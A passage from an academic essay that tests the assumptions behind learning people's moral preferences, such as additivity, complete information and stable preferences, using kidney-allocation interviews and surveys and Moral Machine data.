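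Kamm's Principle of Contextual Interaction similarly allows a property to behave differently in different contexts. Moore made a related claim about value in 1903, that the value of an "organic unity" can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, even though each part keeps its own value. Brown's examples include a dish that tastes disgusting although every ingredient is tasty, and a painting whose two halves are good together because they contrast. Moore and Dancy disagree about whether the parts change or the whole has additional value, but a learner given only choices cannot distinguish these views, and on both of them the effect of one attribute depends on another.

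Critics of holism reply that the examples use the wrong reasons. Keeling cites Roger Crisp and Joshua Gert for the view that additivity holds only for ultimate reasons, which do not derive their force from anything more basic. Waiting time would then be a derivative reason. The ultimate reason might be how long the patient has gone without a fair chance of a kidney, which could have the same weight for everyone. Keeling thinks this reply is not obviously ad hoc. But like redescription, it can explain away any counterexample if its defenders may decide afterwards which reasons are ultimate. The reply has content only if they name those reasons in advance and the same reasons work across many cases.

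Some critics hold that only ultimate reasons add up. Most theories would treat attributes such as years of waiting, weekly work hours and number of dependents as derivative, so the critics' view doesn't support a preference-learning model that adds up the items on a patient profile.

Keeling also argues that the additive model fails even where reasons do not seem to interfere with one another. In some cases either of two reasons is enough to justify an act, and in others both are needed. With the scoring from the running example, the totals with only one reason present are *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*. If either reason is enough, both totals must pass, so both must be zero and zero must count as a pass. If both reasons are needed, neither total may pass, so both must be zero and zero must count as a fail. No single rule about zero can therefore handle both kinds of case.

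Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids this dilemma. The dilemma is less serious for a statistical model, which can estimate a different cut-off for each kind of decision. With two weights of 1, the possible totals are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so a cut-off of 1 requires both reasons and a cut-off of −1 requires only one. The heat-and-rain pattern is a more serious problem because no cut-off makes it additive.

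### The same inference in a survey

An additive learner relies on premise 3 of Rachels's argument when it queries the young-patient chooser about two 70-year-olds and infers that dependents do not matter at any age. Estimating how much dependents matter, not just whether they do, requires a stronger assumption. A survey that varies all the attributes at once makes the assumption harder to see but does not remove it, because the model still fits a single weight per dependent for patients of all ages.

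A survey has an advantage over a philosopher's single pair of cases, because researchers can measure the effect of dependents among young patients and among old ones, and compare the two. If the effects differ, the researchers have evidence of an interaction, provided the comparison allows for the problem Trammell's wines illustrate. Suppose dependents add 0.6 to a patient's utility in every case. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this raises the chance of choosing that patient from 0.50 to about 0.65 if the two patients are otherwise equal. If the patient is already ahead by 4, the chance rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. Dependents would seem to make almost no difference in the second comparison, although they add the same utility in both.

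A more radical possibility is that what matters depends on the alternatives themselves. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses Larry Temkin's idea that the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may vary with the alternatives. Imagine a chooser who favours the patient with more dependents unless the other has waited at least three years longer:

| Patient | Dependents | Years waiting |
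|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

This chooser prefers A to B and B to C because of their dependents, but C to A because C has waited four years longer. The preferences go in a circle, so no utility function can represent them, even one that includes interactions. Kagan's objection is milder because it is compatible with giving each case a number and concerns only how that number depends on the factors.

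### Moral truth and moral judgment

Kagan's argument concerns what makes acts right or wrong, whereas a preference learner models a person's moral preferences. Keswani and colleagues use that term for the person's own views about the right thing to do when others could be seriously harmed, and those views may be mistaken. Considerations could therefore add up in a person's judgments but not in morality itself, or the reverse. For example, someone might add up a few points for each patient because it is quick, even if the considerations actually interact. Another person might follow rules of thumb full of exceptions, even if every exception can be explained by ultimate reasons that simply add.

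Woollard notes that contrasting cases can at most show that many people intuitively treat the difference between doing and allowing harm as important, not that it is important. This is a serious limitation for a theory of morality, but a model of judgment describes how people treat the difference, so their intuitions count as data even if they are wrong. These intuitions are data only about the people who have them, however, and philosophers' reactions to cases about boulders and bathtubs may be a poor guide to how survey participants choose between patients.

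The distinction also matters when an additive model fits someone's decisions badly. One could defend the model by saying that it smooths out inconsistencies the person would reject on reflection, but that defence requires an argument that morality is additive in the attributes the survey happens to list. Crisp and Gert claim additivity only for ultimate reasons, and Schwarz would revise the list whenever an interaction appeared.

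## How people combine considerations when they choose

Choices alone reveal little about how a person made them, because many different rules can lead to the same choice. For a study published in 2025, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States in 2024 while they chose which patient should get a kidney. They recruited the participants through an online panel and asked each to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

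Each participant first said which patient attributes should count, then thought aloud while making three pairwise comparisons. The profiles listed six attributes: years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly work hours after the operation, years on the waiting list and number of past serious crimes. For the first comparison, a script set two attributes that the participant had called relevant against each other and kept the rest equal. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the earlier survey on the stability of moral preferences, where many people had changed their answers to them. Of the 20 participants, 14 chose patient A in one of these comparisons and 12 did in the other.

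### What the participants described

Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold or some other non-linear transformation to an attribute. Three treated the number of dependents as "none or any". One of them explained that whether one child or two might lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. That threshold came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

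Seven participants ignored an attribute when the two patients differed little on it. Two said dependents matter only if either the dependents or the patient is young, since they took a patient's youth as a sign that the children are young. In hard comparisons, eight decided by a single prominent attribute, and four gave each patient points and compared the totals. These groups overlap because several people first dropped some attributes and then decided by the most important one left.

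In the second comparison, three participants chose patient A in different ways, but a learner that records only choices would get the same answer from all three. One saw that every attribute they cared about favoured A. Another counted three advantages for A and two for B. The third dismissed B's two extra years of waiting as a small difference and decided based on years of life.

### Which assumption each pattern breaks

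| What participants described | Participants | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents count as none or any | 3 | Linearity only |
| Waiting time counts only from about five years | 4 | Linearity only |
| Dependents count only if they or the patient are young | 2 | Additive independence |
| An attribute drops out when the patients are close on it | 7 | The existence of a single utility function |
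| One prominent attribute decides a hard case | 8 | Nothing, if the order of priority is fixed |
| Each patient gets points | 4 | Nothing, if each patient is scored separately |

A threshold on one attribute, such as counting dependents only as none or any, is nonlinear but still additive. Keswani and colleagues instead write that the use of thresholds both shows non-linearity and violates the additivity assumption of linear models. They are right, however, that a model given only the difference between the patients cannot represent this rule. The difference is one whether the patients have one dependent and none or two and one, but only the first case matters to someone who counts dependents this way.

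One of their threshold examples is probably an interaction. In the third comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had none and would gain 20. A participant chose A because 10 more years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. By this reasoning, the value of the extra years depends on whether the patient has a child. But the choice alone also fits an additive rule that gives no weight to years beyond 10 and adds a bonus for dependents.

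The two participants who linked dependents to youth most resemble the young-patient chooser. But the six-attribute profiles did not list the patient's age or the dependents' ages, so a learner using these profiles could not have added the right interaction term.

Ignoring small differences is a more basic departure than an interaction. One participant ranked years of life first and turned to dependents only when the patients were close on years. Suppose that "close" means less than five years apart:

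| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

The rule favours A over B and B over C because of their dependents, but C over A because a six-year difference no longer counts as close. These preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with waiting times, and no utility function can reproduce them. The cycle arises because a second attribute decides the choice when patients are close on the first. If a person instead picked at random whenever two patients were close on the only attribute that mattered, the Bradley–Terry rule would fit fairly well, because it already gives a probability near 0.5 when the difference in utility is small.

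No participant was found to have circular preferences, but three comparisons were unlikely to reveal any. Some participants who said they ignored a small difference may also have been weighing it. The participant who dismissed two years of waiting did so when five years of life favored the other choice, and an additive rule with similar weights for the two would have led to the same decision.

The same doubt applies to a participant who reported giving waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second because the patients were closer on everything else. Keswani and colleagues classify this as an interaction. Taken literally, the report describes a different problem, because the weight depends on the *other* patient and neither patient has a fixed utility. But the participant may have meant that waiting time had more influence on the outcome, which can also happen with fixed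 weights. Suppose the weights are 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting. A two-year lead in waiting is then worth 0.4, which is less than a lead of three dependents (0.9) but more than a lead of one (0.3).

Deciding by a prominent attribute can be additive, because a strict order of priority can be written as a sum, like the earlier rule that put waiting time before dependents. It stops being additive only if the prominent attribute differs between pairs of patients, for example because the person first discards the attributes on which the two patients are close.

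Counting points is equivalent to using an additive model if each patient earns points for fixed qualities, such as a normal weight. The participant who found three "pros" for A and two for B used a different rule for at least some attributes, giving the point to whichever patient was ahead, regardless of the size of the lead. When attributes take three or more values, this rule can also produce circular choices, where one patient is chosen over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

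| Patient | Dependents | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 20 |

A is ahead of B on two of the three attributes, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two. This circle remains even if someone gives some attributes more points than others, as this participant did with dependents and years of life, as long as any two attributes together outweigh the third. The problem disappears with yes-or-no attributes, because being ahead on one is the same as having it.

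### How far to trust the descriptions

After the comparisons, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each of five strategies described what they had done, from "not at all" to "perfectly". Three were informal: following one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, and choosing the one that gives most satisfaction or pride. The fourth was a chain of if-then rules with cut-offs. The fifth was to give each attribute a priority weight and then add or compare the weights. Most participants gave their highest ratings to the last two, and participants most often chose the weighting strategy as the best description.

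Participants' agreement with the description of people who "add and/or compare" weights is the main evidence from the interviews for additive models. It is weaker than it looks, because someone who considers only the most important attribute also fits the description, since they compare weights without adding them. When the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say which attributes counted more but could not give precise numbers. This is not by itself an objection to additive models, which are fitted to find numbers that people cannot state. Many participants also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions had not been very useful and relied more on the reasons people gave during the comparisons.

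The reasons people gave are imperfect evidence of how they decided. People may leave out considerations that influenced them or make a decision sound neater than it was when explaining it to an interviewer, and a few participants revised their views as they talked. The two shared comparisons were also chosen for being hard. When every relevant attribute favours the same patient, adding, counting and following a priority order all lead to the same choice, so a set of hard cases probably makes people look less additive than an ordinary survey would.

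The sample supports claims about which rules occur but provides little evidence of how common they are. The 20 participants were not a random sample of Americans. Thirteen were women, and their average position on social issues was well to the liberal side. The researchers stopped recruiting when they judged the material rich enough to compare people's reasoning with computational models, which is sensible for interviews but not for estimating proportions. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 20 would be compatible with anything from about 27% to 73% of the population, and 2 out of 20 with anything from about 1% to 32%.

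### Single values and the effect of numbers

Some psychologists defend a view much closer to the standard model. Cohen and Ahn proposed in 2016 that people facing a moral dilemma compare the overall value of what they could save on each side. As Engelmann and Waldmann describe the method in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, participants stated the personal value of single items and of sets, such as five people, and Cohen and Ahn used those values to predict which set people would choose to save. The theory also predicts that people answer faster when the two values are further apart.

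A later test of this approach, *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, used values from American students to predict the choices of British students. The Americans had rated people in 23 social roles, including a nun, a soldier and a terrorist, against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The British students faced 120 dilemmas in which saving a person in one role would kill a person in another. The more the ratings of two roles overlapped, the less consistently the students chose the higher-rated one and the longer they took. A model based on this overlap accounted for 88% of the variation in the averaged choices and response times.

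That is good evidence that something like a single scale of value lies behind many moral choices, an assumption that would fail if people ignored small differences. It is less informative about additivity, because each person in these dilemmas had only one label, so the students had no attributes to combine. Averaging over participants would also hide circular preferences in any one participant.

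Cohen and Ahn found that the number of items in a set had only a small effect on its value, so five people were not worth five times as much as one. If a model treats the number of people as one attribute, this result violates linearity but not additivity. But a model may treat the numbers of women and men as separate attributes, and then the same result is an interaction between them. For example, suppose the value of a group is the square root of its size. Adding a man to an empty group increases its value by 1, while adding him to a group of three women increases it by only about 0.27. Whether diminishing returns count against additivity therefore depends on how the researcher divides the case into attributes.

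Engelmann and Waldmann also tested directly for one interaction in an experiment. In one version, a prime minister opens a dam to send water to a village, knowing that ten members of another village will die of thirst. The researchers varied whether the water helped 1, 5, 20 or 100 people and whether it saved their lives or only improved them. They also wrote parallel cases about animals and plants. The analysis included 432 participants, who each rated how justified the action was in one case. Saving lives rather than improving them had a large effect (0.25 on η², a standard measure of effect size), and the number helped had a much smaller one (0.06).

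If the two factors interacted, the number helped would matter more for one kind of help than for the other. Engelmann and Waldmann found no significant interaction (p = 0.37). In follow-up tests, the number made a significant difference only when the action saved lives. This might hint at an interaction, but it does not show that the number mattered more for saving lives than for the other kind of help. With 24 versions and about 18 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate interaction. The result still somewhat supports additivity, and it shows that studies do not always find interactions.

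### What a simple model missed in the Moral Machine data

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a much larger dataset of 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In their starting model, which was additive, a group's value was the sum of its members' utilities, plus a penalty if saving the group meant swerving and another if the group was crossing illegally. Each member was one of 20 kinds of character, such as girls, female doctors and dogs. They compared this 22-weight model with a neural network that had more than 3,000 parameters and could combine the same information in any way.

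The additive model correctly predicted 75.6% of choices on dilemmas held back for testing, and the network predicted 76.8%. A rule that looks up the majority answer to each dilemma reached only 80.4%, and that figure is too high because the rule was tested on the same data used to find the majorities. Most of the additive model's errors therefore came from disagreement among people or noise that no model of this kind could predict.

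Although the average gap was small, the additive model made large errors on dilemmas where the car could either stay on course and kill a human crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, with 2,541 responses, the model predicted that about 70% of people would let the human die, but about 30% did. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in utility between a human and an animal. Most people evidently did not add up these considerations in this way when a human life was at stake.

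To find such errors, Agrawal and colleagues compared the additive model with the network's predictions rather than the raw data, because the largest discrepancies with the raw data were often flukes. In the largest, more than 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% had chosen to kill the humans.

They then added terms for the patterns they found and refitted the model. The first terms covered contrasts such as humans against animals and old against young. Later rounds added more contrasts and combinations of two or three conditions, until the model matched the network's 76.8%. The first terms differ from ordinary interactions because they describe the dilemma as a whole, so a group's value now depends on who is in the other group.

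Patterns found by searching a huge dataset can be due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. All three largely confirmed their predictions, but some are more relevant to additivity than others.

The most telling evidence comes from the second experiment, in which participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an extra adult on each side. In any additive model the two adults cancel out, so adding them should not change the choices. The researchers predicted that it would when the child's side was crossing illegally, because people excuse a child for breaking a traffic rule but not a group that includes an adult. Three of the four comparisons with illegal crossing showed the predicted difference. Of the eight comparisons in which the child's side crossed legally or there was no signal, seven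 showed no significant difference.

People certainly attach different weights to age, but this doesn't explain the result well. If each person were adding, the extra adults would leave everyone's choice probabilities unchanged, and therefore the average too. Nor is it likely that larger groups made people answer more erratically, since the effect should then have appeared with legal crossing as well. A modeller could make the result additive again by including an attribute for "an adult breaking the law", but including every such combination in advance is hardly practical, because a plain description of these dilemmas already yields more than 11,000 three-way interactions.

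When the choice was between a man and a dog, participants in the first experiment saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. Agrawal and colleagues infer that people don't give criminals the protection against animals that they give other humans. But an additive model with a low utility for criminals would predict the same ranking. The argument for an additional effect rests on the fit to the Moral Machine data, where a low utility was not enough to explain people's choices.

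The third experiment concerned pedestrians crossing without a signal, which left their right to cross unclear. When the car was heading for the type of person participants tended to value more, such as an athlete rather than a large person, participants saved that person at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the less valued person, the rate was well below halfway. The researchers suggest that people give only the favoured person the benefit of the doubt. But an additive model can also produce a rate below halfway, because halfway is an average of percentages, and under the Bradley–Terry rule equal steps in utility do not produce equal steps in percentage. For example, if the less valued person's utility is 2 lower than the other's without a signal, and legal crossing raises it by 2 while illegal crossing lowers it by 2, that person's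 chances of being saved are 50% with legal crossing, 12% with no signal and 2% with illegal crossing. The 12% is far below the 26% average of the other two.

### Recent evidence from kidney choices

Recent work with kidney cases has not settled how common interactions are. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) analyses human answers to 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The patients differ on one attribute in nine pairs and on two or more in the other five, which the researchers say lets them look at potential interactions. Across all the pairs, about 17% of the answers went against the majority. This figure measures disagreement between people, who could disagree this much even if they all had additive preferences.

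The 14 pairs are too few to estimate the interactions in general. Age takes four values in this design, and drinking and dependents take three each, so an additive model with a free value for each level has seven quantities to estimate. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact adds 16 more. The 14 choice frequencies cannot determine all 23, however many people answer each question.

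## What complete information claims

A larger survey could settle how age, drinking and dependents interact in people's choices, because the patient profiles include all three, but it could not show how any of them interacts with something the profiles leave out. A learner that assumes complete information treats everything outside the profiles as irrelevant.

To make this exact, let z stand for everything about a patient that the person explicitly uses to decide, and let x stand for the attributes that the learner has. The person's utility function is *u*(z). Complete information holds if some function *v* of the recorded attributes always gives the same number:

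*u*(z) = *v*(x)

Under complete information, two patients with the same recorded attributes must have the same utility. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two patients who each have one dependent and have waited three years, and the learner is given only those two attributes. If the doctor prefers one patient because the other keeps missing dialysis appointments, no function of dependents and waiting time can explain the choice.

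Complete information puts no limit on the shape of *v*, so it is independent of additivity. The young-patient chooser satisfies it if the learner has both age and dependents, although the two attributes interact. Even if the doctor adds up dependents, waiting time and missed appointments, the condition fails because the learner lacks one of the three terms.

The word "explicitly" leaves out influences that the person does not treat as reasons. For example, someone might unknowingly lean towards the patient on the left of the screen. That would make their choices harder to predict but would not violate complete information.

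### Similar claims about the person

Complete information concerns what the learner knows about a person's preferences. Calling those preferences "fully known" can also suggest that the person can rank any two patients, settled the ranking before the questions began, or knows every fact they would want to know. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. The table describes four hypothetical members of a hospital committee.

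| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete information | A doctor has ranked patients for years by dependents, waiting time and missed appointments. She has all the facts she wants, but the learner's data leave out the appointments. |
| Complete preferences | A nurse has long believed that dependents and waiting time both matter, and nothing else. The learner has both. He cannot rank a patient with 3 dependents and 1 year of waiting against one with no dependents and 5 years, and he does not think they are equal. |
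| Settled preferences | A lawyer can rank any two patients by dependents and waiting time. The learner has both, and she wants no other facts. On Monday she puts dependents first, but by Friday the questions have persuaded her to put waiting time first. |
| Knowledge of the facts | A former patient has a fixed ranking of all patients by dependents and waiting time, and the learner has both. He would also like to know who will keep taking their anti-rejection drugs, but nobody can tell him. |

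Even with a model that predicted the former patient's choices perfectly, a hospital might not know what he would choose if it could answer his question.

Keswani and colleagues (2024) use "complete information" only in the sense given in the first row. They treat changing preferences as a separate problem, and their utility function already requires that the person can rank any two cases.

### Missing and inferred attributes

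Complete information fails most simply when nobody recorded an attribute the person cares about. In the kidney interviews that Keswani and colleagues published in 2025, almost all of the 20 participants named age, without prompting, as one of the first things to consider, but the six-attribute profiles they then saw did not include it. The omission matters less for the eight participants who used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, because the profiles listed the years of life each patient would gain. It matters more for someone who wants to know a patient's age for another reason, such as guessing how old the children are.

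A committee member with access to a patient's file can use facts that the learner does not have, whereas a survey participant usually knows only what is on the screen and has to infer anything else. Researchers often vary one attribute of an imaginary scenario to learn its effect. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that this works only if the different versions leave people with the same beliefs about everything else, a condition they call information equivalence. This condition often fails. For instance, when a survey describes a country as a democracy, people also change their beliefs about where in the world it is.

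Several interview participants made inferences like this. The one who chose patient A so that the patient would leave behind a young adult and not a child assumed that the dependent was a child, although the profile mentioned only a dependent. Three participants took the hours a patient could work after the operation as a sign of quality of life. Participants also interpreted waiting time differently. Five connected it with how urgently the patient needed a kidney, six with how long the patient had been ill or on dialysis, and four with fairness to those who had queued longest. Some gave more than one interpretation.

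An inferred attribute changes what a learned weight means. Suppose a participant assigns a utility of 0.3 to a patient having dependents and 1 to being under 50, but the profiles do not state age. The participant assumes that 80% of patients with dependents are under 50, compared with 40% of patients without. Having dependents then raises a patient's expected utility by 0.3 + (0.8 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.7, so the learned weight on having dependents is 0.7 instead of 0.3.

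This does not make the predictions worse within the survey. The participant infers the likely age from attributes that the learner also has, so *u*(z) = *v*(x) can hold even though the learner never receives the age. The predictions go wrong when a hospital applies the model to two 70-year-olds whose ages are on file. The model gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the one with dependents, while the participant's odds would be about 1.35 to 1.

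Conjoint experiments are surveys that randomly vary several attributes of a profile, much as kidney surveys do. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), participants often infer facts that the profiles omit. Randomisation lets researchers measure the effect of *stating* an attribute, but that effect includes whatever participants infer from it. In most conjoint experiments, researchers do not ask participants what they assumed, perhaps because they worry that the question would affect the choices.

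Inference can also make a person look inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who fills the same gap with different assumptions on different occasions may answer the same question differently. The learner would record this as noise or a change of mind, even though the person's view of what matters had stayed the same.

### Whether people can rank any two patients

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two patients, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought it described real people inaccurately and was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

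Aumann showed that without the completeness axiom, there can still be a function *u* such that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) whenever the person prefers A to B. But *u*(A) can also be greater than *u*(B) when the person has no preference between them. A learner that fits a utility function to forced choices will therefore rank every pair of patients, including pairs the person cannot rank.

The main philosophical case against completeness is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Ruth Chang in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Let patient A have 3 dependents and 1 year of waiting, and let patient B have no dependents and 5 years. Patient A+ is exactly like A but has waited one month longer. The argument then runs as follows:

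1. The nurse prefers neither A nor B.
2. He prefers A+ to A.
3. He still does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If he were indifferent between A and B, he would have to prefer A+ to B, since he prefers A+ to A.
5. So he is not indifferent between A and B, and his preferences are incomplete.

One reply is that the nurse has a preference but has not worked out what it is. An observer cannot easily rule this out, although people can remain stuck even with plenty of time and all the facts they want. John Broome suggests instead that it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

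Another reply rejects step 4. Perhaps the nurse notices an extra month when nothing else differs but not when the patients differ in several ways. He would then be treating nearly equal patients as equal, and that kind of indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next. A larger improvement helps to test this reply. If an extra year of waiting does not settle the matter either, it becomes less plausible that the nurse is overlooking a small difference.

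Raz concludes that in such cases the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. She starts with a version of A who is such a poor candidate that B is clearly better, then imagines improving that patient in small steps until the result is A. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B must be comparable. Critics object that reasoning by small steps is unreliable, because it would also prove that a man who loses one hair at a time never becomes bald.

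Raz and Chang write about the value of options, and a person could have firm preferences between options that are incomparable in value. The more pressing problem for a preference learner is that the Bradley–Terry rule cannot reproduce the pattern of choices, whatever explains it. Suppose the nurse, when forced to choose, picks A+ over A 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and picks A over B half the time. Odds multiply under the rule, so he should also pick A+ over B at 19 to 1. If he picks A+ over B only about half the time, no utility function fits all three frequencies.

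### What people mean by flipping a coin

In a pilot study for *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, based on age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group could answer "flip a coin" instead of choosing, and the other had to pick a patient. For each question, the researchers identified the patient who received more votes.

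| | Could flip a coin (62 people) | Had to choose (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the more popular patient | 581 | 751 |
| Votes for the less popular patient | 74 | 149 |
| Coin flips | 275 | – |
| Popular patient's share, without coin flips | 89% | 83% |
| Popular patient's share, with coin flips split evenly | 77% | 83% |

If people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed equal to them, people who had to choose would presumably have split evenly on those questions, and the popular patient would have received about 77% of their votes. The popular patient actually received 83%. If the groups were otherwise alike, this would mean that people who wanted to flip a coin picked the popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, so many of them evidently leaned toward one patient.

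McElfresh and colleagues rejected the equal-split explanation at p < 0.01. Their chi-squared test assumes the 1,830 answers are independent, but they came from only 122 people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

They also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Participants seem to have been able to compare the patients but thought the difference too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. A learner trained only on forced choices would give a large weight to one extra drink a week.

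In a larger survey, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs, and again only one group could flip a coin. In that group, 26 people never did. For the other 106, McElfresh and colleagues compared several accounts of when a person flips a coin. They fitted each account to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half.

| The person tends to flip a coin when | People whose answers it predicted best |
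|---|---|
| The patients' utilities are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly ahead on every attribute | 0 |

A neural network predicted best for 30 of the remaining people, and simpler baseline models did for the other 6. These counts are rough because there were only 20 test answers per person. Even so, near-ties were the best explanation for only about a quarter of the people who used the coin.

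The zero in the last row does not necessarily count against Raz, whose cases typically involve options that are each better in some way. The model in that row also assumes that people judge a patient by the attribute on which the patient compares worst, and this assumption could explain the poor fit. The study also could not have detected incomparability directly, because McElfresh and colleagues assume complete preferences and record every coin flip as the same third response. "These patients are equal" and "I cannot compare them" therefore look the same in the data. They also cite Chang for the idea that people hesitate when the difference between two options is too small, but on her account options can be on a par and still differ greatly.

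They report that some indecision models also beat the standard logistic model for people who had to choose. This is probably weak evidence about indecision, because the two most successful models fitted those answers equally well, though one assumes people are undecided when the utilities are close and the other when they are far apart.

### Whether preferences are settled before the questions

A learner that pools all of a person's answers assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes shown in a different order. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. Their analysis covers 19 people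 in one study and 52 in another, where each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

Stability here means the share of occasions on which a person picked the patient they chose more often. A person who always chose at random would score about 59% on average over 20 occasions, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck.

On the easy pairs, stability was about 99% or higher. On the three divisive pairs in the larger study, it was between 86% and 88%. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided people, and its stability was about 90%. So on these four pairs, people departed from their usual choice 10–14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

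Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they reversed it at that step on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions. People also did not seem to be rushing when they departed from their usual choice. On one divisive pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answers.

This alone does not show that anyone changed their mind. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a person with a fixed utility difference of 1.8 between two patients has about an 86% chance of picking the favoured one each time. Boerstler and colleagues found that people answered divisive pairs less consistently when their fitted scores for the two patients were close (a correlation of 0.43), as the rule predicts. The test is partly circular, though, because the scores came from data that included the repeated answers,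 and inconsistent answers make the two scores closer.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 88% for an artificial chooser who followed a fixed order of priority. The researchers take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the artificial chooser never made an inconsistent choice, so ordinary noise in people's choices could account for some or all of the gap. An artificial chooser with fixed weights and realistic noise would have been a better comparison.

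Models of *different* people agreed on about 74% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only about 6 percentage points more than with others. This comparison exaggerates the instability because the models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, while each single-session model used at most 60 answers and was therefore less precise.

### Noise or a change of mind

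A later study with many more participants, *Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence of real change. It analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with eight attributes per patient. Again, six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

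A person with fixed preferences and constant noise would be hard to predict, but would not become harder to predict with time. Two of their sessions should disagree equally often whether they are one day or ten days apart. In this study, models trained on sessions further apart agreed less. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but statistically significant. Among the least stable participants, models trained on one session also made more errors the later the questions were asked, and this increase was significant for three of the four training sessions.

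Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how well their models from successive sessions agreed.

| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers, stable model | 147 | Relied on fewer attributes |
| Consistent answers, changing model | 49 | Relied on fewer attributes, starting from more |
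| Inconsistent answers, stable model | 55 | Kept using many attributes |
| Inconsistent answers, changing model | 153 | Kept using many attributes and changed their importance |

The reported correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in attribute importance is weaker evidence for the last pattern than it first appears. The researchers measured the shift as a running total, which can only go up, and they had selected this group partly because its models changed. The move towards fewer attributes does not have this problem, although its correlations are modest (−0.23 and −0.19).

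That move has at least two plausible explanations. People may get tired and fall back on the attribute they care about most, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they think. Or they may work out their views as they go, as psychologists have found with other unfamiliar choices, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues stress that these explanations can't be told apart from choices alone, even with several sessions per person. The study also lasted only about two weeks and involved laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so it provides little evidence about how a transplant doctor's views change over a career.

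In the 2025 interviews, where participants explained their reasoning, four of the 20 changed their opinion about whether an attribute was relevant. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that work hours should not matter, but began to take them into account during the second comparison as a sign of quality of life. These participants seem to have been forming a view, since they gave reasons for the change. But the interviewers' questions may have prompted the changes, and ordinary surveys don't include questions about reasons.

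Six participants expressed uncertainty or had no clear strategy. Four of them said that they needed more information to make a firm judgment and that it might change their answer. Like the former patient on the imagined committee, they lacked facts, and their preferences may have been stable. One of the four had tried giving each patient points and got stuck when the totals seemed equal. The other two gave reasons that were unclear or inconsistent from one comparison to the next, though Keswani and colleagues allow that they may not have learned enough about how these two decided.

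## Learned weights when interactions are left out

An additive model can get the weights wrong if some attributes interact, even when the person has settled preferences and knows all the relevant facts, and the learner has every attribute the person uses. The errors in the weights depend on which patients the survey included.

### What a wrong model converges to

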